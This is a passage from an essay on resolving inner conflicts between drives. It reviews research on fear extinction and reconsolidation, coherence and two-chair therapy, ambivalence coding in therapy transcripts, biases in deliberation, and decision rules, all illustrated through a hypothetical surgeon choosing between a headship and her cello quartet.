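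To find out what suppression does to a drive, researchers would have to follow people who have given something up, ask some to keep it out of their minds, let the others think about it freely, and then give everyone a chance to take it up again. The experiment with shelved goals that Kappes and Schattke describe comes closest to this, but nobody asked its participants to suppress anything. They had only stopped pursuing a goal, and for many that was enough to make it matter less. If the surgeon's wish to play does fade, the years without playing may have weakened it more than switching off the radio did.

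## Whether an inner conflict can dissolve

Nobody in these experiments tried to change what the participants believed, but some conflicts depend on a belief. The surgeon's conflict, for example, might depend on her believing her old teacher's opinion about concert standard. If she stops believing it for good, there is no wish left to suppress, but the belief and the conflict may both return if she has only learned to overrule it.

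Memory researchers have asked whether a new experience can erase an old emotional lesson or only suppress it. Psychotherapy researchers have tracked what clients say about their conflicts from session to session to see whether the two sides are reconciled or one comes to dominate.

### A new lesson beside the old one

A rat will freeze when it hears a tone that has several times been followed by a mild shock. If an experimenter then plays the tone many times without a shock, the rat gradually stops freezing. Psychologists call this *extinction*, though the fear usually hasn't died out. Pavlov found that an extinguished response can return by itself after a rest. Later researchers found that it also tends to return when the animal hears the tone in a different place, or after a shock that comes without warning.

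The fear could hardly return so easily if extinction had erased what the animal first learned. Most researchers think the animal has learned both that the tone means a shock and that it doesn't, and acts on one or the other depending on the circumstances.

Suppose that when the surgeon was twelve, her teacher stopped her halfway through a piece and told her, in front of the other pupils, that nobody wanted to hear it. Decades later she plays carols with her son, nobody minds her mistakes, and her dread of playing badly fades. If this is extinction, she has learned that playing badly is fine at home at Christmas, but the older lesson is still there. The dread might return after a few years without playing, in a concert hall, or when a guest winces. Her conflict would have dissolved only for as long as the newer lesson outweighed the older one.

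This is a little like suppression, because a belief she now rejects persists and she has to keep it down. But keeping it down doesn't frustrate either of her drives. She would mainly want to know how long this will last.

### Reopening a memory

The brain takes hours to store a new memory in lasting form, a process called *consolidation*, and certain drugs can disrupt the memory during that time. In 2000, the neuroscientists Nader, Schafe and LeDoux reported that a memory can be disrupted again after an animal recalls it. The brain apparently has to store the memory again, which is called *reconsolidation*.

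Researchers taught rats to fear a tone. A day later they played the tone once to bring the memory back, then immediately injected the amygdala, a region essential to learned fear, with a drug that stops cells from making new proteins. When the rats heard the tone the next day, they froze much less than rats that had received an inactive injection. The drug had no such effect if the researchers didn't play the tone first, or if they waited six hours after playing it to give the injection. Recalling the memory seemed to make it vulnerable to disruption for a limited time.

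Researchers could not give people this drug, so Schiller and colleagues (2010) tried to use the same period without a drug. On the first day, volunteers learned to expect a mild shock when they saw a square of a particular colour. On the second day, they all went through extinction, but one group saw the square as a reminder ten minutes beforehand, another saw it six hours beforehand, and a third had no reminder. On the third day, fear, measured by how much the volunteers' skin sweated, had returned in every group except the one reminded ten minutes before extinction. About a year later, the researchers retested some of the volunteers and still found a difference.

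This result was remarkable because any therapist could use a reminder at no cost. Unfortunately, it has not held up well. Chalkia and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment after registering their plans in advance, and fear returned whether or not people had seen the reminder. A 2016 meta-analysis by Kredlow, Unger and Otto had found a small to moderate benefit in humans. But averages of published experiments tend to be too favourable because researchers often don't publish failures, whereas a registered replication is published whatever it finds. Researchers still study the method, and *The Use of Behavioral Reconsolidation Interference in Depressive Disorders* (2026) discusses it as a possible treatment for depression.

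Even the results in animals may not show erasure. In 2015, Ryan, Tonegawa and colleagues gave mice a drug of the same kind just after the mice had learned to fear a cage, and the mice later behaved as if they had forgotten. But they froze when the researchers used light to switch on the brain cells that had been active during the learning. The experiment interrupted the first storage of a memory rather than a later one, but it shows that a memory can survive after every outward sign of it has disappeared.

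### Coherence therapy

The psychotherapist Bruce Ecker relies heavily on reconsolidation in his account of *coherence therapy*, which he developed with Laurel Hulley. The therapist assumes that a troublesome reaction makes sense given something the client once learned, often without putting it into words. The client first identifies this emotional lesson and feels its force again. She then finds an experience of her own that flatly contradicts it, and repeatedly attends to both at once. Ecker claims that experiencing the contradiction while the memory is open to change erases the old lesson.

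The surgeon would remember the lesson she had when she was twelve until she felt her face burn, and while it was burning, picture her son asking for "Good King Wenceslas" again because he liked how it sounded. Reassuring herself beforehand that the teacher was a snob would not count. Ecker says such arguments counteract what she learned back then but leave it intact, much as extinction does.

He looks for three signs that the lesson is gone: its old triggers no longer set off the reaction, the symptom stops, and the client needs no effort to keep it from returning. These are close to the observations about effort and stress that would help distinguish dissolution from suppression in the surgeon. The signs are sensible, but an extinguished fear can also meet them for a long time. In Schiller's experiment, the volunteers in every group were calm at the end of the second day, and differences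 between the groups appeared only on the third.

Some experiments suggest that a memory becomes open to change only when something surprising happens during recall, which fits Ecker's insistence that contradiction is necessary. But this condition also lets defenders of the theory easily explain any failure to replicate by saying that the reminder was too surprising or not surprising enough. Unless they can specify the right amount of surprise in advance, they can learn nothing from a failed experiment. Most of the support for the therapy itself comes from reports of individual cases, where nobody can see what happened to the memory. A client may well recover just as Ecker describes, but for some other reason, such as finally having told someone.

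### A fear can be wrong

The laboratory work shows that drugs given after recall can greatly weaken a rat's learned fear. It is doubtful whether a well-timed reminder has a similar effect in people. Nobody has shown that either method changes what a person values.

A conditioned fear contains a prediction, that a shock will follow the square, and experience can disprove it. A love of the cello contains no prediction, so experience can contradict only the beliefs connected with that love, such as that playing badly is shameful, or that a surgeon who leaves at six will lose her colleagues' respect. If the surgeon's conflict rests on one of these beliefs, Ecker's method might in principle dissolve it. She would still have a scheduling conflict, because the quartet and the department both want her on Thursday.

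The experiments that come closest to testing a drive are on addiction. In 2012, Xue and colleagues reported that people who had been dependent on heroin craved it less when they saw drug cues, even six months later, if they had been briefly reminded of the drug before extinction. A craving is much more like a wish than a fear of coloured squares is. But if the procedure did weaken the desire for heroin itself, it would have partly deleted that desire. Most addicts would welcome this, but the surgeon would not want the same done to her love of music.

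Ecker's method also depends on someone judging which lesson is mistaken. Eric learned as a child that disagreeing was unsafe, which was probably true then but was no longer true in his adult life. Someone who still lives with a violent relative may have learned the same lesson and still need it. If she sets it beside a pleasant afternoon with a tolerant friend, the two will seem to contradict each other, even though disagreeing is safe with the friend and still unsafe at home.

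### Two chairs

Most therapists who work with inner conflict try to change how the two sides treat each other, whether or not the underlying memories change. In a *two-chair dialogue*, an exercise from Gestalt therapy, the client speaks for one side, then moves to the opposite chair and answers for the other. The surgeon might begin as her ambition and tell the empty chair that serious people do not turn down a department for late Beethoven. Then she would switch chairs and say how that felt to hear and what she wanted. The exercise resembles CFAR's written one, but focuses more on each side's feelings and wants than on its beliefs about the world.

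Greenberg and Webster (1982) studied 31 people who used two-chair dialogue over six weeks to work on a decision they felt torn about. They counted a person's conflict as resolved if, in the dialogues, one side criticised, the other expressed feelings and wants, and the critic then softened. People who resolved their conflict in this way were less undecided and less anxious afterwards than those who did not.

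Everyone in the study did the exercise, so the comparison cannot show that it helped. Those who were closest to deciding may also have found it easiest to soften. Still, the result is interesting because the harsh side was the one that changed. If the surgeon's ambition softened, she might find that it came from a fear of ending up like a colleague whom the department quietly passed over. She could then be kinder to both her ambition and her music. But she might not play any more often, because a softer ambition can still determine how she spends her time.

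### Coding a conflict moment by moment

Researchers at the University of Minho have studied transcripts of therapy sessions to see how such conflicts end. They start with *innovative moments*, in which a client thinks, feels or acts differently from the pattern that brought her to therapy. Clients often take these back at once. *Ambivalence resolution in emotion-focused therapy* (Braga, Oliveira and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a client who says that she has been less depressed lately, but that it won't last because she is a depressed person. The researchers call the second half of such a remark a *return to the problem* and use it as their measure of ambivalence.

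A client who does not take back the new thought may resolve the conflict for the moment. The researchers sort these resolutions into *dominance*, in which the new position imposes itself on the old one, and *negotiation*, in which the two respond to each other. *Innovation and ambivalence* (Gonçalves, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difference with an imaginary client, John, who is always on guard against humiliation. If John says he no longer cares what anyone thinks of him, that counts as dominance. If he says that the opinions of people close to him matter but that he can do without everyone else's approval, that counts as negotiation.

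Dominance in this sense is almost the opposite of rule by the strongest drive. The old position has been stronger, often for years, and the new position overcomes it. A client whose conflicts all end in dominance could be someone whose suppressed wishes are finally prevailing.

### Sarah

The Minho group has most fully described the case of a woman they call Sarah, who was 35 and divorced and had major depression. She gave in to other people on nearly everything, found it hard to say what she wanted, and had come to distrust people and withdraw from them. She recovered after 18 sessions of *emotion-focused therapy*, which helps clients make sense of their emotions using exercises such as two-chair dialogue.

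Braga and colleagues examined three sessions each from the beginning, middle and end of her treatment. Dominance made up 86% of her resolutions in the early sessions, 63% in the middle ones and 47% in the last. Negotiation made up the rest, rising from 14% to 53%. She returned to the problem after 24% of her innovative moments in the early sessions and 3% in the last ones.

In the second session, Sarah was trying to stop feeling responsible for belongings that a former roommate had left in her apartment. She told herself to "just cut it right there", and said that this was her life and she did not have to track people down to return their things. By the tenth session, she would ask herself whether a request suited her before she agreed to it. In the sixteenth, she recalled that the change had begun "a little bit on the aggressive side", and that for a while she had worried she would not find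 a balance.

Every resolution is either dominance or negotiation, so the fall in dominance and the rise in negotiation are a single finding. Negotiation's share would also have risen if Sarah had negotiated as often as before and merely stopped making defiant remarks. Dominance still made up almost half of the resolutions at the end, even though Sarah got better. Braga and colleagues had not expected this, because in the assimilation model dominance occurs only in the early stages of change. They suggest that Sarah may have had no other way to begin changing, because her need to please people had silenced her for so long.

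Sarah's therapist also helped negotiate the settlement. In the excerpts from the tenth and sixteenth sessions, it is mostly the therapist who puts it into words, saying that Sarah might accommodate people after checking whether she wants to, or that she is finding a way that works both for her and for them. Sarah agrees, but her problem was that she agreed too readily with what people wanted, so her agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from almost any other client. However, she brought up the need for balance herself and said that other people were very important to her.

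In the tenth session, she decided to help people if it suited her. Her wish to please them no longer overrides everything else. She still acts on it, but only as far as is compatible with her other wishes.

### More clients, and a different pattern in grief

Braga, Ribeiro and colleagues (2018), in *Ambivalence resolution in brief psychotherapy for depression*, applied the same method to every session of 22 clients with depression. Six had emotion-focused therapy, six had cognitive-behavioural therapy, and ten had narrative therapy, in which clients revise the story they tell about themselves. Negotiation made up a growing share as treatment went on in clients who recovered, but was almost absent throughout in those who did not. More dominance and more negotiation both predicted less ambivalence, and negotiation was the stronger predictor.

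The pattern was much the same in all three kinds of therapy, which counts against the idea that clients negotiate simply because emotion-focused therapists teach them to hold dialogues. The group had developed its coding system from six clients in emotion-focused therapy, including Sarah. If the larger study included the same six, as seems likely, the researchers tested their categories partly on the clients they had used to develop them.

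Part of the link between resolution and ambivalence comes from how they are defined. An innovative moment cannot be coded as a resolution if a return to the problem immediately follows it. A session with many resolutions will therefore tend to have few returns, regardless of what is happening in the client. But this rule applies equally to dominance and negotiation, so it does not explain why negotiation was the better predictor.

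Braga, Batista and colleagues (2021), in *Ambivalence resolution in meaning reconstruction grief therapy*, studied people with complicated grief, meaning grief severe and lasting enough to need treatment. Among those who recovered, negotiation increased until the middle of therapy and then fell, while dominance fell and then increased. Those who did not recover showed much dominance and little negotiation overall, as in the depression study. Negotiation therefore seems to have accompanied recovery in both groups, but in the mourners who recovered, the new position was becoming more dominant by the end.

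A distinction in Braga's doctoral thesis, *Ambivalence Resolution in Psychotherapy* (2017), may explain some of this. In a close study of five grief clients, she separated dominance, in which the new position controls the old one, from escalation, in which it only struggles to. Escalation declined and dominance grew in the recovered clients, while the opposite happened in the others. Braga concluded that dominance and negotiation probably both help resolve ambivalence, and that escalation is associated with failure.

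Escalation is familiar to anyone who has vowed several years in a row to give up smoking. The depression studies did not separate it from dominance, so their unrecovered clients may have scored high on dominance because they kept declaring victories they had not won. Gonçalves and colleagues describe one such client, Mary, who thought herself stupider than everyone else. She declared that she would stop worrying about what others thought of her work, but she continued to explain away each of her successes. If much of the dominance in the depression studies was of this kind, they show that negotiating works better than declaring victory, but they are weaker evidence about how it compares with one side actually winning.

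The direction of cause is also uncertain. Someone recovering from depression has more energy and less to fear, so she may find it easier to be generous to a part of herself she used to fight. Ribeiro, Braga and colleagues (2016), in *Therapist interventions and client ambivalence in two cases of narrative therapy*, compared two depressed clients whose shared therapist responded to their ambivalence in much the same way, with a mixture of challenge and support. Thomas, who did well, could usually take up a challenge at the level the therapist proposed, while Gisela, who did badly, responded below that level. The researchers infer that the therapist was asking for more than Gisela could yet manage. If they are right, an ability to negotiate could be partly a sign of how much progress a client has already made.

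The measure of ambivalence has similar limits. *Ambivalence in narrative therapy* studied ten clients, five of whom recovered. Both groups returned to the problem at similar rates at first and less often as therapy continued, though the recovered clients improved more. A client can evidently contradict herself less and still be depressed.

### Which side is the problem

Coders have to decide what the client's problem is before they can recognise an innovative moment. Each coder reads all the transcripts and lists the problems independently. The coders then agree on a common description and look for exceptions to it. This makes them consistent. In the study of Sarah, their agreement was 0.89 on whether a client had resolved a conflict and 0.82 on how, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But coders can agree perfectly even if the description they share is questionable.

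The description also varies from client to client, as it should. For Sarah, the problem was that she gave way to people. *Ambivalence in Emotion-Focused Therapy for Depression* (Ribeiro, Mendes and colleagues, 2014) mentions another client, Jan, who insisted on being strong and independent, so for her the innovation was to admit to weakness. A third client, George, was depressed about his low income and felt he had failed his family. When he said that he was less depressed about it than before but still found the anguish over money frustrating, the coders marked the second half as a return to the problem. They may have been right, but George was apparently still short of money, and his frustration may have been a response to that.

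Psychologists who work in closely related ways differ on which side of an inner conflict they call problematic. Stiles and others who follow the assimilation model use the word for the excluded voice, because that is how it appears to the client's usual self. The Minho group uses it for the usual self, because it shuts the other voice out. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that the two approaches are compatible, since both regard the real problem as a lack of communication between the sides. That may be so in theory, but someone coding a transcript still has to choose which side to label problematic.

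In the surgeon's case, the coding would depend on this choice. If she came to therapy exhausted and lonely, a coder would probably treat her devotion to work as the problem and an evening with the quartet as an innovation. If she came because she kept deleting her application for the headship, the same coder might see her music as a way of avoiding responsibility. If she then said she had told the violist she was leaving and felt relieved, this would count as a return to the problem under the first description and as progress under the second. Neither of her drives is a symptom, and a method designed for depression has no neutral way to record a conflict between two worthwhile aims.

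Choosing a side is much easier to defend in the case of Susan, a 38-year-old woman whose husband was violent, because few people would want her to have settled on partly excusing him. Gonçalves and Ribeiro (2011), who first distinguished the two processes in *Narrative processes of innovation and stability within the dialogical self*, describe a forgiving voice in her that excused him and a second voice that resisted this. Several people were pressing her to forgive him. She eventually said that she no longer excused his behaviour and that the forgiving voice had gone.

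Susan's case also shows how poorly the coding separates dissolution from suppression. Gonçalves and Ribeiro present it as one voice overpowering another. But her forgiveness had depended partly on a hope that things would change with time, and she gave up that hope when she realised they were "worse than I ever imagined". If she still wanted a safe marriage but no longer believed that forgiving him would bring her one, her conflict ended because a belief changed, which is closer to dissolution than to suppression. If she still longed to forgive him and silenced the longing, it was suppression. Gonçalves and Ribeiro maintain that silenced voices persist and can return, but what Susan said in the session is not enough to tell whether hers did.

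### Good compromises

The category of negotiation is just as mixed. It includes setting conditions, as people do in a compromise. It also includes the two positions encouraging each other or accepting each other's concerns, which could be a compromise, a dissolution, or simply a kinder way of refusing. The researchers count it as negotiation when Sarah, in her last session, accepts that her feelings of being lost and out of control made sense at the time. This was surely good for her, but she was making peace with her past, and we can't tell from the passage how much room she now gives her wish to please people.

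Coders also know only what the client says in the session, so transcripts are a poor record of how far each of her drives is satisfied. Coders cannot check whether she went to the party or spent her Saturday moving somebody's furniture again.

The best candidate for a real dissolution comes from grief. Gonçalves and colleagues describe a dilemma in which a bereaved person wants to enjoy life again, but another part of her would rather suffer because suffering keeps her connected to the person who died. Suppose a widow realizes that she is just as close to her husband when pruning his roses as when crying in the car. She can then enjoy life again without losing any of that closeness. Her two wishes conflicted only because she thought suffering was her one remaining tie to him.

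Negotiation declined towards the end of therapy. This could be because the conflict had dissolved for many of the recovered mourners, leaving them less and less to negotiate about, or because their wish to go on living had suppressed their wish to mourn. The transcripts might even contain the same sentence in both cases, since a widow could say "I'm allowed to be happy" when she has found another way to stay close to her husband or when she is trying not to feel guilty.

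An absence of conflict at the start of therapy is also hard to interpret. Gonçalves and colleagues suggest that a client who shows little ambivalence may be flexible enough to welcome change or too rigid to consider it. Such rigidity resembles the unopposed ruling drive in Nietzsche's account.

Sarah's sessions fit compromise best. She still cared what people thought of her but no longer did whatever they asked, and nothing she said suggests that her need for their approval had rested on a single mistake that she then corrected. In the larger studies, some of the recovered clients' conflicts may have dissolved, but these cases would have been coded as negotiation or even, as with Susan, as dominance.

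## How deliberation changes the considerations it weighs

Sarah and the other clients talked their conflicts over, and the surgeon thinks hers over on walks. Either method settles a conflict fairly only if the weight the person gives each point stays the same while she compares them. Experiments suggest that it often changes. Someone who leans towards one option begins to rate the points in its favour more highly. She may also rely too much on reasons that are easy to put into words, and fail to think of goals that compete with the one she is pursuing.

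Nietzsche claimed that the intellect serves whichever drive is already in control. These biases could help that drive, but they could also help a weaker one that happened to get ahead early or was easier to explain.

### A libel case

Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, asked students to judge an invented lawsuit. An investor called Smith had posted a warning about a software company, Quest, on an internet message board. Quest's share price collapsed, and the company went bankrupt and sued him for libel. The two sides disagreed on six points, including whether the message was well founded, whether Smith meant harm, and whether the internet is more like a newspaper, which libel law covers, or a telephone system, which it doesn't.

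Before they heard about the lawsuit, the students rated points similar to those in the case, each as a separate question, on a scale from −5 to 5. They then read the case, gave a verdict and rated the points again. They split almost evenly, with 26 for Quest and 22 for Smith, but three-quarters chose one of the two highest levels of confidence. Positive scores favored Quest. The average for students who found for Quest rose from 0.37, slightly on its side, to 1.42, while the average for those who found for Smith fell from −0.20 to −1.56. At first, both groups mildly agreed that the internet was like a newspaper and like a telephone system. By the end, each group accepted the comparison that supported its verdict and rejected the other.

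The students might have reached a verdict first and then adjusted their ratings to justify it. To check, the researchers told 30 of them to hold off, because another judge was about to rule on a related case, and asked only for a provisional leaning and a set of ratings. These ratings had already shifted about as far as they ever would. A provisional leaning can be a decision in all but name, but six of the 30 later changed sides, so at least some of them were still thinking. (The researchers left these six out of the main analysis.)

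### How a small lead grows

Holyoak and Simon explain the shift by *constraint satisfaction*, a process in which a network of linked ideas settles into a state where the ideas fit together. Each argument and each verdict has a level of activation. Ideas that support each other raise each other's activation, and ideas that conflict lower it. The links work in both directions. Believing that Smith meant harm makes a verdict for Quest more attractive, which in turn makes it easier to believe that his message was unfounded. The two verdicts also strongly inhibit each other. After many rounds of adjustment, one verdict and nearly everything that supports it are highly active, and the other side is not.

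The researchers simulated this on a computer. They gave an imaginary student nearly neutral opinions, each with a strength of 0.01 for or against, except for an objection to regulating the internet, which had a strength of 0.02. Then they added the links between arguments and verdicts, most with a strength of 0.10. After 50 rounds, the activation of the verdict for Smith had reached 0.92 out of a possible 1, and the simulated student had accepted all of Smith's arguments. Because the process has a random element, the same opinions could also produce a verdict for Quest. The real students' verdicts were also hard to predict, since only one of the ten questions they had answered beforehand, the one about regulating the internet, indicated how they would decide.

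Suppose the surgeon is almost evenly divided about Thursdays, and on Monday a colleague she admires says she would run the department well. She now leans slightly towards the headship, which makes the department's problems seem more interesting and the violist's intonation a little worse. Both impressions add to the headship's appeal. If the violist had complimented her instead, the same process might have favoured the quartet. The process therefore favours the drive that gets ahead early. A much stronger drive will usually be ahead from the start, but when two drives are close in strength, the early leader could be the one that matters slightly less to her over the year.

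### Considerations that should not affect each other

In another experiment, Holyoak and Simon described Smith to some students as an honest critic of the companies he invested in, and to others as an unscrupulous manipulator. Among those who read the second description, 78% found for Quest, compared with 28% of those who read the first. The second group was also more inclined to believe that Smith's message was unfounded and had caused the collapse.

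Some of this is sensible, because a manipulator is more likely to post something untrue. But his character has no bearing on other points, such as whether the internet resembles a newspaper, so changes in those ratings are more telling. They moved in the predicted direction, and although the direct comparisons were not statistically significant, a statistical model of the whole pattern found small indirect effects. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a leaning affects loosely related judgements than that it affects unrelated ones.

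A choice between jobs is closer to the surgeon's situation. Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004), in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, offered 80 students two imaginary jobs. One paid more and gave more holiday, while the other had a shorter commute and a private office. They varied which job was in a lively part of town, and this largely determined the choice. The job with the private office attracted 92% of students when it had the better location and 28% when it didn't. A lively location is a reason to take a job, but it doesn't make a private office any nicer. Yet students then rated the other features of the job they had chosen more favourably than before, and those of the rejected job less favourably. They also changed their minds about how much most of these features mattered.

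A second experiment left out the location, and the shifts were smaller and less consistent. Students who preferred the better-paid job changed their ratings before they decided, but the change among the others was not significant until after they had decided, and then only on one measure. The researchers suggest that the legal case produced larger shifts because its arguments were more ambiguous. A higher salary is clearly better than a lower one, but people can reasonably disagree about what the internet resembles. The surgeon's considerations are mostly ambiguous too. She can't measure exactly how much the department needs her or how good the quartet still is, so her opinion of both could shift a good deal.

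*Coherence Shifts in Attribute Evaluations* reports five experiments on two real motives, pleasure and health. People rated snacks for both, chose between two, and rated them again. The second ratings favoured the chosen snack more than the first had, and the shift was larger when the choice was difficult. If the same holds for larger choices, such as between a career and the cello, deliberation is least neutral when the drives are nearly equal, which is also when people are most likely to deliberate.

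### How long the shift lasts

The shift tends to disappear quickly. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) repeated the job choice, then told students that both companies had moved out of state and asked them to rate the same features again. After a week, the ratings had returned to their original levels. In a larger experiment with two pairs of jobs, the ratings returned within about 15 minutes in three of the four groups. The researchers conclude that the process temporarily exaggerates existing preferences but does not reverse them.

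The surgeon would probably still love the cello after such a shift, but she might lose her place in the quartet. If she writes to the violist while the headship seems most attractive, the others may have found another cellist by the time she sees the two options as she did before. She would then want to play as much as she used to, but no longer have Thursdays with the quartet. Simon and colleagues think such a return to earlier preferences could help explain why people regret decisions.

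Her shift may also last longer than the students' did, because they had no stake in the jobs and no reason to think about them again, whereas she will pass the loft every day. The researchers expect people to rebuild their preferences when they keep revisiting a decision. She could also rebuild hers in the other direction. *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* reports a study of another legal case in which people who changed their preferred verdict changed their evaluation of the facts to match.

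The surgeon may have trouble noticing any of this, because people misremember what they used to think. Holyoak and Simon asked students in the libel experiments to recall their original ratings, and told some of them not to give their current opinions. In the experiment on Smith's character, the recalled ratings fell between the original and final ones, and correlated slightly more with the final ratings (0.57) than with the original ones (0.52). The delay was only about half an hour. After a month, the surgeon might sincerely say that she had been losing interest in the quartet for years.

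She might even be happier for believing it. *Positive Illusions (2005)* describes two year-long studies of students looking for jobs. The students thought their preferences had been more consistent than they were, and those with this illusion felt less distress during the search and more satisfaction at the end. They also received more job offers, which could account for some of the satisfaction. But the result is another reason not to take the surgeon's peace as a sign that she had weighed both drives fairly. To check, she could write down on the first day how much each consideration mattered to her and look at the list only after she had decided.

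### After the choice

Psychologists had studied a related change since 1956, when Jack Brehm asked women to rate household appliances, let them choose one of two to keep, and had them rate everything again. On average, the women rated the chosen appliance higher than before and the rejected one lower. The usual explanation is that people find it uncomfortable to have given up something good, so they come to think less of it.

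In 2010, Chen and Risen pointed out that this pattern could appear even if choosing changed nothing. Suppose a woman slightly prefers a toaster to a radio but gives both a 6. She chooses the toaster because she prefers it. When she rates them again, the toaster will probably come out ahead, because she preferred it all along and her first ratings were imprecise. Chen and Risen found some of the same spreading in people who had rated everything twice before they chose.

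Other researchers responded by designing choices that could not reveal existing preferences. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan told people that the names of two holiday destinations had flashed on a screen too fast to read, when only nonsense had appeared, and asked them to pick one. People still rated the destination they believed they had picked more highly afterwards. A 2021 meta-analysis of experiments that avoid Chen and Risen's problem concluded that choosing does change preferences. The surgeon's wish to play may therefore weaken a little because she has turned the quartet down. This would protect whichever drive had prevailed, but it couldn't determine which one prevailed, because it happens only after the choice.

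Chen and Risen's objection also applies to much of the evidence on libel and jobs, because the researchers often grouped people by their choices and then compared their earlier and later ratings. A student who found for Quest might have leaned further towards it at the start than her first ratings showed. But the objection can't explain why Smith's character affected other ratings, since the researchers decided who read which description. It also doesn't easily explain why the job ratings returned to where they started. If the choice had only revealed what students preferred all along, their ratings should have stayed apart a week later.

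### Reasons that are easy to give

In one experiment, people who explained their preferences before choosing liked their choice less than others did, although Brehm's result suggests that people come to like whatever they choose. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, showed 43 women five posters. Two were paintings, a Monet and a Van Gogh, and three were humorous, including a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". Half the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest wrote about their studies and career plans. Then they all rated the posters and chose one to take home.

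About 95% of the group that hadn't given reasons took a painting, compared with 64% of the group that had. About three weeks later, an experimenter called to ask whether they still had the poster, had put it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and what they would sell it for. The women who had given reasons were roughly half a standard deviation less satisfied than those who hadn't.

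Wilson and colleagues think the paintings were harder to explain. The women who analysed their reasons found about twice as many for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, though hardly anyone in the other group wanted one. These women then adopted the attitude their reasons implied, and the correlation between their reasons and their ratings was 0.93. Once they got home and stopped analysing, they presumably went back to judging posters as they had before.

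A drive can therefore gain from reflection just because its attractions are easy to state. The surgeon can say that the headship brings a higher salary, better staffing and shorter waiting lists. When she tries to explain the quartet, she may manage only that it is nice to get out of the house. If she believes her list, she will underrate the quartet while the list is fresh in her mind. Salamon's guess about why Internal Double Crux misled people is similar. The drive that is easier to explain need not be the stronger one, or even ambition. A surgeon who longed for the headship without knowing why, but could talk all evening about late Beethoven, would be biased in favour of the quartet.

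The surgeon's experience with music might protect her. Giving reasons seemed to do little harm to women who had taken more art courses, perhaps because their reasons were more consistent and closer to what they already felt. But the difference between them and women who had taken fewer courses was not statistically reliable by the most direct test. The surgeon has also had 34 years to learn to talk about music, and being able to talk about it is not quite the same as knowing what she would miss.

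The effect needs a much larger test. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had found that students who analysed their reasons agreed less with experts about strawberry jam. The later study measured satisfaction instead, because a person who disagrees with experts about jam has not made a mistake if she enjoys it. But only eight of the women who gave reasons in that study chose a humorous poster, and the researchers reached six of them by telephone. A related claim, that people choose better after a distraction than after careful thought, has not replicated well. *On making the right choice* describes a replication with 399 people whose results fit the view that no such advantage exists. The replication did not test the effect of giving reasons, but it shows how much small experiments on deliberation can mislead.

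Even if the poster result holds, it does not count against all reflection. Wilson and colleagues say that people who attend to their feelings without trying to explain them do not seem to change their attitudes in this way. The surgeon might therefore do better to notice how she feels after a rehearsal and after a meeting than to list the merits of each. Two-chair dialogue may carry less of this risk than an exchange of written arguments because it emphasizes feelings and wants.

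### Considerations that never come up

Reasons can gain or lose weight only if the person thinks of them. The goal shielding that can keep the cello out of the surgeon's mind for days could also keep it out of her deliberation. In 2002, Shah, Friedman and Kruglanski studied shielding by measuring how quickly people recognised words. After briefly seeing a word for a goal they were committed to, people were slower to recognise words for their other goals. The effect was stronger when people were more committed to the first goal and when the other goal served the same larger purpose. It was weaker when pursuing the other goal would help them reach the first.

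If the same happens over longer periods, whichever drive is active while the surgeon reflects will gain. If she decides about September at her desk in the hospital, her ambition will usually be the active drive, and she may overlook the quartet. She might also forget the waiting lists if she decides at a rehearsal. At work, she would remember concerts that raised money for a scanner more easily than evenings with the quartet, because those concerts would help her ambition.

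These experiments measured delays of a fraction of a second, but she has a month, which is enough time to remember almost anything. If shielding depends on commitment, it should also be weaker while she is undecided. It could matter more once she has accepted the post, when she would have fewer chances to notice that she had decided badly. Reflecting in both places would be a simple precaution.

### When people see both sides

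The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that some conflicts between values make people think more carefully. In a 1986 study, he asked students for their views on public policies that set one value against another, such as freedom against equality. He scored their answers for *integrative complexity*, meaning how far the students recognised different points of view and explained how to weigh or combine them. They tended to score higher when they held both values strongly and about equally. When one value mattered much more to them, they could dismiss the other in a sentence.

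Tetlock did not assign the students their values, so those who cared about both sides may have differed from the others in other ways. The students were also only giving opinions, whereas the surgeon will have to live with a choice. Still, the finding is evidence against the idea that reflection is only a search for reasons to do what one already prefers. A person with two strong drives may look for an arrangement that serves both.

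This seems to conflict with the snack experiments, in which close choices produced the largest shifts. But someone can describe a trade-off fairly and then, while deciding, come to see the losing side as less important than she had written. The surgeon might fill a page on Tuesday with what she would lose by leaving the quartet, and by Friday find most of it sentimental. Tetlock's result suggests that a weak drive fares worse, because people are least likely to think in terms of trade-offs when one of the values matters little to them. If music mattered much less to the surgeon than her career, she might never write the page.

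## Which decision rules leave a weaker drive with something

Even if the surgeon writes the page anyway and considers both drives without bias, she still has to reach a decision, and some ways of doing so leave the weaker drive with nothing.

Economists and decision theorists have rules that make "negotiation" and "conquest" more exact. To compare these rules with invented figures, suppose she has 100 free hours this season and gives c hours to her career, which has a weight of 0.8, and m hours to the cello, which has a weight of 0.2.

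### Adding satisfactions

The simplest rule is the *weighted sum*. She multiplies each drive's satisfaction, or *utility*, by its weight, adds the results, and picks the division with the highest total. If every hour satisfies a drive as much as the hour before, she maximises

0.8c + 0.2m

An hour of work adds 0.8 and an hour of playing adds 0.2, so all 100 hours go to her career and none to the cello. The result would be the same if the weights were 0.51 and 0.49, so a drive can get no time even when it matters almost as much as its rival.

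Most wishes are not like this, since the tenth hour of scales is less welcome than the first. Suppose instead that utility grows with the square root of the hours, so that four hours satisfy a drive only twice as much as one. She now maximises

0.8√c + 0.2√m

If her career has all 100 hours, moving one hour to the cello loses about 0.04 on the career and gains 0.2 on the cello. She should keep moving time until another minute would lose as much as it gains, which happens at 94.1 hours for her career and 5.9 for the cello.

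Suppose her brain gives each moment to the drive that bids highest, as in the model that Sotala draws on, and a drive bids less as it gets more of what it wants. Although one drive wins each moment outright, she will still reach the same compromise over the season, with six hours for the cello, without any negotiation.

### Multiplying gains

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a different rule for two parties who could both gain from an agreement. It starts from each party's *fallback*, which is what that party gets without an agreement. In the weighted version, for each possible division, the surgeon subtracts each drive's fallback from its utility to find its gain, raises that gain to the power of the drive's weight, and multiplies the two results. She then picks the division with the highest product, ignoring any that would leave a drive worse off than its fallback.

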